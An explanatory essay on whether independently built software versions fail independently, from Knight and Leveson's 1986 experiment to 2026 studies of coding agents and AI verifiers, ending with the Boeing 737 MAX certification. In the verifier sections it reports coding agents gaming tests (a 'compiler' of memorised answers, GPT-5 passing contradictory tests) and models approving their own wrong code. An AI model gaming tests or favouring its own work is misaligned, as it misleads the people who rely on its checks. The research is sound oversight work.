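In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program took a set of radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had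 to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared the program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already handled several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times.

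But the programs often failed together. At least two failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and on two inputs eight of them did. To work out how many coincidences to expect, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate and calculated the probability P that two or more unrelated programs would fail on the same input. Over n inputs, the number of coincidences K should be close to nP, and

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

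measures how far it departs from that. A z above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The actual z was 100.51, which implies that nP was only about 126. Coincident failures were therefore ten times as common as independence predicts.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student handled only one of those cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and every input that broke the second also broke the first. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

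These shared mistakes can't have come from the programmers being taught together, because Knight and Leveson found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities. They also didn't blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests catch individual slips but miss common misconceptions. In the second case, testing would make the surviving faults more alike.

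They were careful not to overgeneralize the result. It concerns one small problem, which the students solved in 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They recommended delaying use of the method in life-critical systems until there was more evidence, but didn't claim that it never works.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis, a professor at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment in papers and talks. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length. Avizienis argued that the students had followed a "casual programming process" instead of his method, which sets strict rules for specification, testing and communication. The critics also thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. A later experiment at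 UCLA used a 64-page specification for a flight-control program. Its six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that their students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the earlier experiment's inputs might have been unusually hard. They also pointed out that the later UCLA team had counted identical faults but never tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults differ. The longer specification prescribed many of the algorithms and intermediate results, which would have limited diversity.

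Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence came from a third experiment, led by NASA. It also found that versions did not fail independently, even though its 20 versions came from a process much like UCLA's and one of the critics was on the team. None of the critics' experiments that Knight and Leveson list had tested for independence.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, however. Avizienis had predicted a "low probability" that versions would make similar errors, without saying how low. Knight and Leveson refuted the much stronger claim of statistical independence, which some engineers had assumed when calculating their systems' reliability. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs that voted failed on about 0.004% of inputs, far less often than the average single program but much more often than independence would imply.

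### Why unconnected teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 why independence is too much to expect. Let q(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this the difficulty of the input. If two teams have no influence on each other, the probability that both their programs fail on x is q(x)². In use, a system meets many different inputs, so the joint failure rate is the average of q(x)² over all of them:

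P(both fail) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

Here E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The second equality rearranges the definition of variance. The first term, (E[q])², is how often both versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice two versions will always fail together more often than that.

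Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability q = 0.1, and no version ever fails on the rest. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. The first version fails only on hard inputs, so when it fails, the second version's chance of failing rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

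Voting also helps less. Averaging 3q² − 2q³ over the inputs, a majority of three versions fails on 2.8 inputs in 10,000. This failure rate is 3.6 times lower than a single version's, far less than the earlier 300-fold gain.

Voting can even make errors more likely, because it favors the more common interpretation, whether or not it is right. The majority's chance of being wrong, 3q² − 2q³, is larger than q when q is between one half and 1. In an invented example, 70% of a model's sessions misread "any hour" in the pump's specification as an hour on the clock, so the majority of three sessions misreads it 78% of the time.

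The model describes an average pair of versions, and a particular pair may do better or worse. In most projects nobody can work out q(x), because that would take many versions of the same program. So an engineer whose two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses can't claim that both fail together only once in a million uses, and has to test the combined system. According to Littlewood and colleagues, about 4,600 uses without a failure are needed for 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. For once in a million, the figure would be 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

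### Different methods instead of different people

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work in deliberately different ways, for instance in different programming languages. Method A then has its own difficulty function, q_A, and method B has another, q_B. The probability that a program from each fails on the same input is

E[q_A q_B] = E[q_A] E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two methods with opposite weaknesses can do better than independence.

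Suppose that methods A and B each have trouble with 1% of inputs, and that a program written by either method fails on a tenth of that method's hard inputs. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, a program from A and a program from B never fail together. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the two programs fail together on one input in 100,000, which is a tenth as often as two programs from the same method but ten times as often as independent programs. They fail together less often than independent programs only if fewer than one in 100 of A's hard inputs are also hard for B.

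Writing the versions in different languages may not be enough to make them fail separately. The students who forgot one of the two angles would probably have forgotten it in any language. Proof and testing seem more likely to miss different faults. In Philipp's study, for example, published test results exposed an encoder fault that the prover had let through. Checking against test results can miss faults on rare inputs, which a proof covers as easily as common ones.

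### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Coding agents make it easier to repeat the 1986 experiment. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) did so in June 2026, using the original specification. It used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models between them. Each model had to write one program in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal, which makes 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve failed to deliver a program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers.

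Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Their results are compared with those of 1986 below. The students' averages come from *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000), which reanalysed Knight and Leveson's data. The students' expected number of coincidences is derived from z.

| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
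|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | About 126 | 115.36 |
| Mean failures of a single program | 698 | 387.44 |
| Mean failures of a majority of three | 37 | 130.99 |

The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many coincident failures as independence predicts, and the students' had ten times as many. The agents' lower ratio makes them look misleadingly independent, because one very bad program accounts for most of their 115 expected coincidences. The figures for each language are more informative. Independence predicts fewer than three coincidences among the 13 Pascal programs, but there were 419. There were also 419 among the Rust programs and 419 among the Python programs. Since there were only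 429 in all, the programs in each language must have failed together on almost exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faults were in two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this fault incorrectly reports that the points don't fit.

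Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fits two other conditions, where the specification doesn't settle which of two angles to compare and rounding makes the answers differ. It is less convincing for the circles, where the specification is clear but the programs computed something else. That error is more like the 1986 mistakes, which came from a poor grasp of geometry and rounding. It would also be harder to prevent, because nobody would notice anything to clarify in the specification.

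Changing the language or the agent system did little to make programs fail on different inputs. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different agent systems.

### How much voting helped the agents

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures per million fell from 387.44 to 130.99, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with agents is useful.

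Both figures need qualifying because 27 of the programs never failed, and any group of three with at least two of them has a majority that never fails. This is true of 10,296 groups, so only the other 1,548 groups without failures can be credited to voting. Those make up 22% of the 7,000 groups in which a majority could have failed.

The worst program failed 10,469 times, and leaving it out lowers the average for single programs from 387 to 173. The published figures don't include the average for groups of three without that program, but it must lie between 112 and 140, since no group failed more than 419 times. Without the worst program, then, voting cut failures by about a fifth to a third, instead of two thirds. Protection against an occasional terrible program is still useful, but a manufacturer could also get it by testing each program more thoroughly, since a fault that shows up on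 1% of inputs is easy to find.

When the worst student program is also excluded, the students' average falls from 354 failures for a single program to 32 for a majority of three, an 11-fold improvement. The agents' programs were better than the students', but voting among them helped far less because so many made the same mistake about circles.

This is the most direct comparison available between human and AI versions, and it suggests that AI versions fail more alike than human ones. But it covers only one problem, and one fault dominates the agents' results. The two experiments also used different random inputs and reference programs. Some systems contributed a dozen or so programs from closely related models, so the agents were not really 48 separate developers. The specification has also been public for decades, so some models may have learned from the same published solutions.

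### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had twelve models solve each of 224 tasks, like those in programming contests, in five languages with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, including edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

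On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, 72% did.

To measure how much this reduces the benefit of voting, they simulated majority votes. On average, groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and groups of five achieved 44%. The share of problems solved correctly rose from 88% for a single program to 90% for three and 91% for five.

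What the programs had in common affected the result:

| Group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two models, languages or styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Some of the shortfall has nothing to do with AI. The calculation treats every test within a category as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that unconnected human teams would also fall short of 1 when tests vary in difficulty. The gap between 0.27 and 0.44 is a better guide to the effect of sharing a model. Using another provider's model to check code may also help, but an experiment on builders can't show this.

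Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. The task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, and those programs checked totals such as the size of the grid instead of how the values were arranged. A manufacturer that saw 16 patterns might conclude that it had 16 unrelated faults. Voting would mask some of these failures, but on some inputs the shared fault would still make most of the programs fail at once.

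Contest problems are short and precisely worded, which should make misreadings rarer than with a real specification. The study also excluded problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, and none of its twelve models was among the strongest of 2026. Stronger models would fail less often, but it is unclear whether their remaining failures would be less alike. In this study, the stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models, but repeated runs of the same model still failed alike.

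### Several ordinary versions or one good one

The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that voting among versions is still worthwhile when their failures are dependent. He compared three ordinary versions with one excellent version built for the same money, and concluded that the three would fail less and that their advantage would grow as the reliability target rose.

There is good evidence for the first part. In Littlewood and colleagues' reanalysis of the students' data, a majority of three failed 19 times less often than a single program, on average. A second version can also help without a vote. Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review describes an experiment with commercial programmers in which the system tested the first version's result and switched to a second version if the result failed the test. This masked about 70% of the first version's failures. But some groups of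 three students' programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement doesn't guarantee that a particular system will be more reliable.

The second part is much weaker. To simulate better development, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst students' programs one at a time. The advantage of voting fell from 19-fold to sevenfold, then climbed erratically to as much as 92-fold, which broadly supports Hatton. NASA's 20 versions showed the opposite trend. Voting brought a 64-fold gain under conditions where single versions failed about 6,400 times per million inputs, but only a twofold gain where they failed 38 times. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance which trend a project will follow, which seems right.

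Aircraft makers have also disagreed about using separately written versions. Airbus used them in the A320, A330 and A340, but the certification of those aircraft didn't rely on them. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which help to catch errors in the requirements. That is a serious drawback if most dangerous errors are in the requirements, since versions written to the same wrong requirement will agree.

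Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) attributes the new interest in the method to language models, which have made extra versions cheap. This helps Hatton's case only somewhat, because a single good version is cheaper too, and the manufacturer still has to pay for a specification precise enough that correct programs agree, a voting program, and the computers to run several versions at once. The manufacturer could instead use the same model time to write more tests or a proof for one version.

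The 2026 results also favour choosing one good builder. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while the better of the two reached 0.98 alone. In Ron and colleagues' study, none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests ever failed, so using Codex alone would have beaten voting across all five agent systems. But nobody knew this in advance, because the 200 acceptance tests didn't distinguish the Codex programs from those with the circle fault. Doing so took a million inputs and a trusted reference program. Voting is therefore most useful to a manufacturer that can't tell which of its builders is best.

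### Looking for disagreements before release

A second version may be more useful during testing, when a disagreement can prompt a person to find out which program is right. In Ron and colleagues' data, 777 of the 1,128 possible pairs contain at least one program that failed. In all but 121 of these, the two programs failed on different sets of inputs, so on at least one input one was right and the other wrong. Comparing outputs would therefore have revealed a fault in at least 84% of the 777 pairs. Unlike voting, which needs most of the programs to be right, comparison can reveal a fault when only one of the two is right.

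Comparing the versions' outputs doesn't require a reference program, but somebody has to read the specification and settle each disagreement. That could take a long time if correct programs often differ slightly because of rounding, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. Settling a disagreement may also reveal a fault in the specification, and Ron and colleagues propose research into using shared faults to find ambiguous wording.

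For the pump, one model could write the dose function in SPARK and another in C, and a tester could run both on a million random sequences of requests. If one version counts doses over the past 60 minutes and the other restarts its count on the hour, they will disagree when a sequence includes large doses at 9:55 and 10:05, and the tester will ask a clinician what "any hour" means. But if both restart on the hour, they will agree on every sequence, and the tester may take that as strong evidence that the pump is safe.

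## When one AI checks another's work

A verifier that works from the specification could still catch a misreading that both versions of the dose function share. If the verifier is also an AI, the pump maker has to decide what should separate it from the AI system that wrote the code.

### What can separate two AI systems

A verifier can have a *fresh context*, meaning it starts a new session and sees none of the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. It can also run on a *different model*, usually from another company. It can have a *different objective*, so nothing in its instructions or training rewards it for approving the builder's work. The builder may also be unable to start, configure or stop the verifier.

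Sion and April match these separations to the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012:

| IEEE 1012 | Equivalent for AI systems | A breach in the pump project |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may use a different model | The verifier reads the builder's explanation of "any hour" |
| Managerial | The program that runs the builder can't start, configure or stop the verifier | The builder requests a review when it chooses and ends it after one complaint |
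| Financial, renamed *incentive independence* | The verifier's objective doesn't depend on the builder's success | The verifier's instructions ask it to get the change released by Friday |

A project can have one kind of independence without another. OpenAI offers a plugin that lets Anthropic's Claude Code call OpenAI's Codex to review code, as Xu and Chen (2026) mention in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*. The two models come from different companies, but if the builder decides when to request a review and which files to show, the reviewer has no managerial independence.

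Replacing financial independence with incentive independence makes sense because a model has no salary to protect, but budgets still matter. In Sion and April's study, an independent check of one small service typically used 67,000 to 126,000 tokens, the fragments of text that suppliers charge for. If the builder's session sets the verifier's token budget, it can leave the verifier with too few tokens, much as a late project can take money from its verification team.

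### Rules for an AI verifier

Under Sion and April's rules, the builder's own tests are never sufficient evidence for a release. The verifier writes its first tests from the specification and freezes them before it sees the code. It may then read the code and add tests, but it can't change the earlier ones.

The verifier also keeps its tests from the builder. When the program fails, the builder receives only a *counterexample*. For the pump, this might be that two requests for 10 mg, ten minutes apart, both went through despite the hourly limit. The verifier doesn't repair the fault, because it would then have a stake in the code. At the end it reports what remains unverified, and a person decides whether to release the software.

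There is good evidence for withholding tests from the agents that write the code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. They passed nearly all the visible tests and did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers. The paper calls the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably an ordinary failure to make features work together.

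Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) isolated cheating in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the specification, so that any program that passed had to violate the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks, drawn from real software projects, despite instructions to put the specification first and leave the tests alone. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may cheat less.

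Counterexamples are a reasonable compromise, since they show the builder what went wrong without revealing the tests. A builder could still add an exception for the one reported case, so the verifier has to rerun all its tests after every repair.

### What a fresh session found

Sion and April tested fresh contexts and different models, but not managerial or incentive independence. They registered their models, hypotheses and analysis before the main runs, so they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote every program. Two models that weren't under study, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote two of the three services, along with their specifications, hidden tests and faults, so that Sion and April didn't rely only on faults they had designed themselves. Each of the 46 faults was a small edit that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught.

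The results, averaged over five runs of each service, were as follows:

| Who wrote the tests | What the verifier saw | Faults found | Wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Everything, including its own reasoning | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Fresh session, same model | Specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Fresh session, same model | Specification and code together | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Fresh session, same model | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
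| GPT-5.5, from another provider | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The main comparison was between the builder and the fresh session that read the specification before the code. They found 34 of the faults equally often. The fresh session found 11 of the other 12 more often than the builder did, and the builder found the remaining one more often. If neither had an advantage, a split at least that uneven would occur about six times in 1,000 (p = 0.006).

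The fresh context may not explain the whole gain. Verifiers that saw the code also received up to six altered versions of the program that their tests had failed to catch, and could add tests for them. The builder got neither this help nor the same number of extra tokens to improve its own tests. The session that saw only the specification got no altered versions either, and its gain over the builder was about half as large. That smaller gain is probably a better estimate of what a fresh context adds, although Sion and April didn't register the comparison in advance.

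Reading the code did no harm here, but every program was correct, so this result is a poor reason to show a verifier the code first.

Starting from the specification also helped sessions notice a gap in it. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one service, including how to ignore capitalization outside the English alphabet. Same-model sessions that began with the specification raised that question in three or four of the five runs. The builder and the session that saw the code from the start never raised it. A verifier that asks what "any hour" means before anyone writes the pump's code may be more useful than one that finds a fault later.

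### When the checking goes wrong

After the runs, Sion and April found a defect in their *harness*, the program that runs the tests. Some tests expected the harness to supply a list of values, but it never did. These tests failed on every program, including the reference versions, and made up 282 of the 323 tests counted as wrong. The defect made the verifiers look worse, because they got no credit for faults that those tests could have caught.

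If any failed test blocked a release, the most thorough verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases, or 8 of 15 with the harness repaired. The builder's own tests would have blocked none. Since every final program was correct, the experiment could measure how often such a gate would block correct programs, but not how many bad ones it would stop.

Eight is surprisingly high given that only 0.7% of the tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. If wrong tests occurred at random at that rate, about half of all 100-test suites would contain at least one. Most of the wrong tests in the study required something the specification had left open.

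The builder noticed the harness defect before the researchers did. In one case it replied that the tests had failed because the harness had called them without their arguments, and it left its code unchanged. This is a good reason to let a builder object to a counterexample. But a person should settle the objection, because a builder that can dismiss counterexamples is judging its own work.

Harness defects can also hide problems. Xu and Chen tested software that has one company's agent review another's work, and found it had recorded reviews as complete when the reviewer received as little as 1% of the text. It had also accepted a verdict from a reviewer program that ended with an error. A blocked release prompts somebody to investigate, but a pump maker could keep relying on a review that wasn't done properly.

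### Whether a different model helps

There were 13 faults that GPT-5.5 found less often than the same-model verifier, and none that it found more often. But GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this work, and it used only a little over half as many tokens. With one pair of models, any effect of changing provider can't be separated from differences in ability and effort, so the result doesn't show that using another provider is useless.

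Separating them requires each model to check both its own work and the other's. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, did this with 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the program, couldn't run anything, and returned a final version. These are the shares of programs that passed the hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
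|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the better reviewer of both models' programs. There is no sign here that having a different model review the code helps in itself, since the mixed pairs got 200 of 232 programs right and the same-model pairs got 204.

The experiment also supports the rule that verifiers should not repair code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that had failed and broke 13 that had worked.

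A different model may still notice different things. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. The mixed pair's 85 also includes the best of three Claude runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

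Two sessions of the same model also find different problems, so it is easy to overestimate the effect of changing models. In Song's data, two fresh Claude sessions shared 52% of their findings, and a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a trial where two models reviewed the same change and each found problems the other missed. Nobody had run either model twice under the same conditions, so the paper rightly draws no conclusion about the models.

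The clearest evidence against letting a model judge its own code comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), in which ten models judged programs without knowing who wrote them. Three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong programs but only 37–52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct programs than of other models'. So these reviewers were stricter with other models' code, but not necessarily better at finding its faults.

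### Rules that no reviewer knows

A reviewer can find a violation of an unwritten rule only if it already knows the rule. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in three small experiments, each using five short functions with one planted bug apiece. AI reviewers examined each function five times without a specification. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, in every run. It did worse when the code broke a professional convention, and it missed one such bug, which involved how to estimate interest rates between two dates, all five times.

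The third experiment used four reviewers: Claude, Codex, Gemini and Amazon Q. One function broke a rule of ICD-10-CM, the US system of diagnosis codes, that the code for an external cause, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed the violation in every run, 20 times in all. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that international rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, but Claude confirmed the swapped figures as the correct rule in all five runs.

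Zietsman also wrote automated checks that caught every bug, but he knew where the bugs were, so this is weak evidence of how well such checks would work in practice. The experiments are too small to estimate how often reviewers miss errors, and two of the four reviewers use Anthropic models.

Zietsman attributes the misses to models sharing their training. That may be part of it, but a human reviewer who had never heard of the diagnosis rule would miss the violation too. Changing models helped with the fuel reserves because one of the models happened to know the reserve rule. Writing the rule down is more reliable than changing models. In an early run of the second experiment, comments in the code stated the conventions, so the reviewer could check the code against them. Zietsman removed the comments because they were acting as a specification.

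The same problem would arise if the pump's weight limits appeared only in an internal document that nobody gave the verifier. Using several models wouldn't supply the missing limits.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially among accurate models and among those from the same developer or with the same underlying design. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Most of these questions were multiple choice and had nothing to do with code, but the pattern suggests that picking the two most accurate models as builder and verifier may make verification less independent.

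### What an approval is worth

Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment has the least favourable results for AI verifiers. Ten models each judged 2,180 programs, half of them wrong, that coding agents had written for real open-source projects. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct programs. Jin and Chen (2026) had already found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that older models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

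The best reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5, which accepted 77% of wrong programs and rejected 7.8% of correct ones. If it reviewed 1,000 changes to the pump's software, of which 100 were wrong, it would accept 77 of the wrong changes and about 830 of the correct ones. So 8.5% of the accepted changes would be wrong, compared with 10% before the review. It would reject about 93 changes, of which only 23 would be wrong.

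These results seem to conflict with a verifier finding 95% of planted faults, but the tasks were very different. Sion and April planted faults by making small edits to correct programs with precise specifications. Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that an agent had left in work it submitted as finished, which excludes most of the obvious ones. In their study, models also wrote the specifications from the hidden tests, and no person has yet reviewed those specifications, so some programs counted as wrong may meet the specification as written.

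AI reviewers do better when the task is to point out bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's top five findings included 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed before a change was merged. This is a strong reason to add an AI reviewer to a human one. The figure doesn't measure how many of the other findings were false alarms, and the agents did worse on a company's large internal projects.

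A counterexample is more useful than a verdict because other people can check it. If the verifier reports two requests that together break the pump's hourly limit, an engineer can run them and compare the result with the specification without trusting the verifier. Specific findings also help the builder. For two models that Cuadron and Gupta tested, one round of feedback naming the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three rounds reporting only that verification had failed. An approval gives the engineer nothing comparable to run, so the pump maker still needs other evidence that the program is correct.

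## Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators get much of their evidence about a safety-critical product from its maker, and must decide how much of the judging to leave to the maker too. Aviation regulators leave a great deal through *delegation*, which means letting a manufacturer's own staff make findings on the regulator's behalf. The engineer who decides whether an aircraft's flight controls comply with the rules may therefore work for the company that designed them.

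### Why regulators delegate

The FAA delegates certification work partly because manufacturers have far more engineers, who also tend to know the aircraft better. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA set up after two 737 MAX crashes and that included specialists from nine other aviation authorities. It counted about 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that acted for the FAA and 45 in the FAA office that supervised it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and the office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programmes. The report also noted that most authorities around the world delegate and gain expertise by doing so.

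US law lets the FAA delegate certification work, such as tests and inspections, to any qualified private person. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appoints and supervises individual engineers, called designees, who may be a manufacturer's employees or consultants. Under an *organization designation authorization*, it authorises a whole company, which selects and manages the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing has one of these authorisations.

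A delegate's basic task is to make a *finding of compliance*, a formal decision that part of a design meets a particular regulation. The FAA decides which regulations apply to a new aircraft, can reserve any finding for its own engineers, and issues the *type certificate* that approves the design. It can also withdraw a delegation. The FAA therefore makes the final decision, but bases it largely on findings by the manufacturer's staff.

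The FAA at first let Boeing's delegates accept about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance. It delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents about the function that later contributed to both crashes. The panel concluded that extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, which the FAA did not do here.

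### How MCAS grew

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit in a different position, which made the aircraft handle differently in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft has a sensor on each side of the nose to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

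Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on 191 more.

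The first hazard assessments depended on how fast a pilot would react if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree before the pilot responded, which Boeing thought was manageable. In November 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing included this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that anyone passed it to the FAA.

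Boeing also used a questionable calculation. It classed an MCAS failure as hazardous, which meant that the failure's probability had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

The system itself could therefore fail 1,000 times as often as the limit suggests. The panel pointed out that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance it believed was meant for choosing flight tests. Applying that figure would make sense only if a failure did little harm in all other conditions, but both crashes began in an ordinary climb after take-off.

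In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting as an FAA delegate also agreed. In December 2015 another delegate asked whether a single sensor failure could set MCAS off, but Boeing kept the design.

The largest change came in March 2016. Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help near a stall at low speed. The first version acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, the *New York Times* reported in 2019. Boeing removed the g-force condition because a low-speed stall can happen without a high g-force, so a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS. Boeing also raised the limit on each MCAS stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.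 At 0.27 degrees per second, the full movement takes just over nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to react would have to overcome all of it.

Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after the redesign. The project's chief engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee he hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

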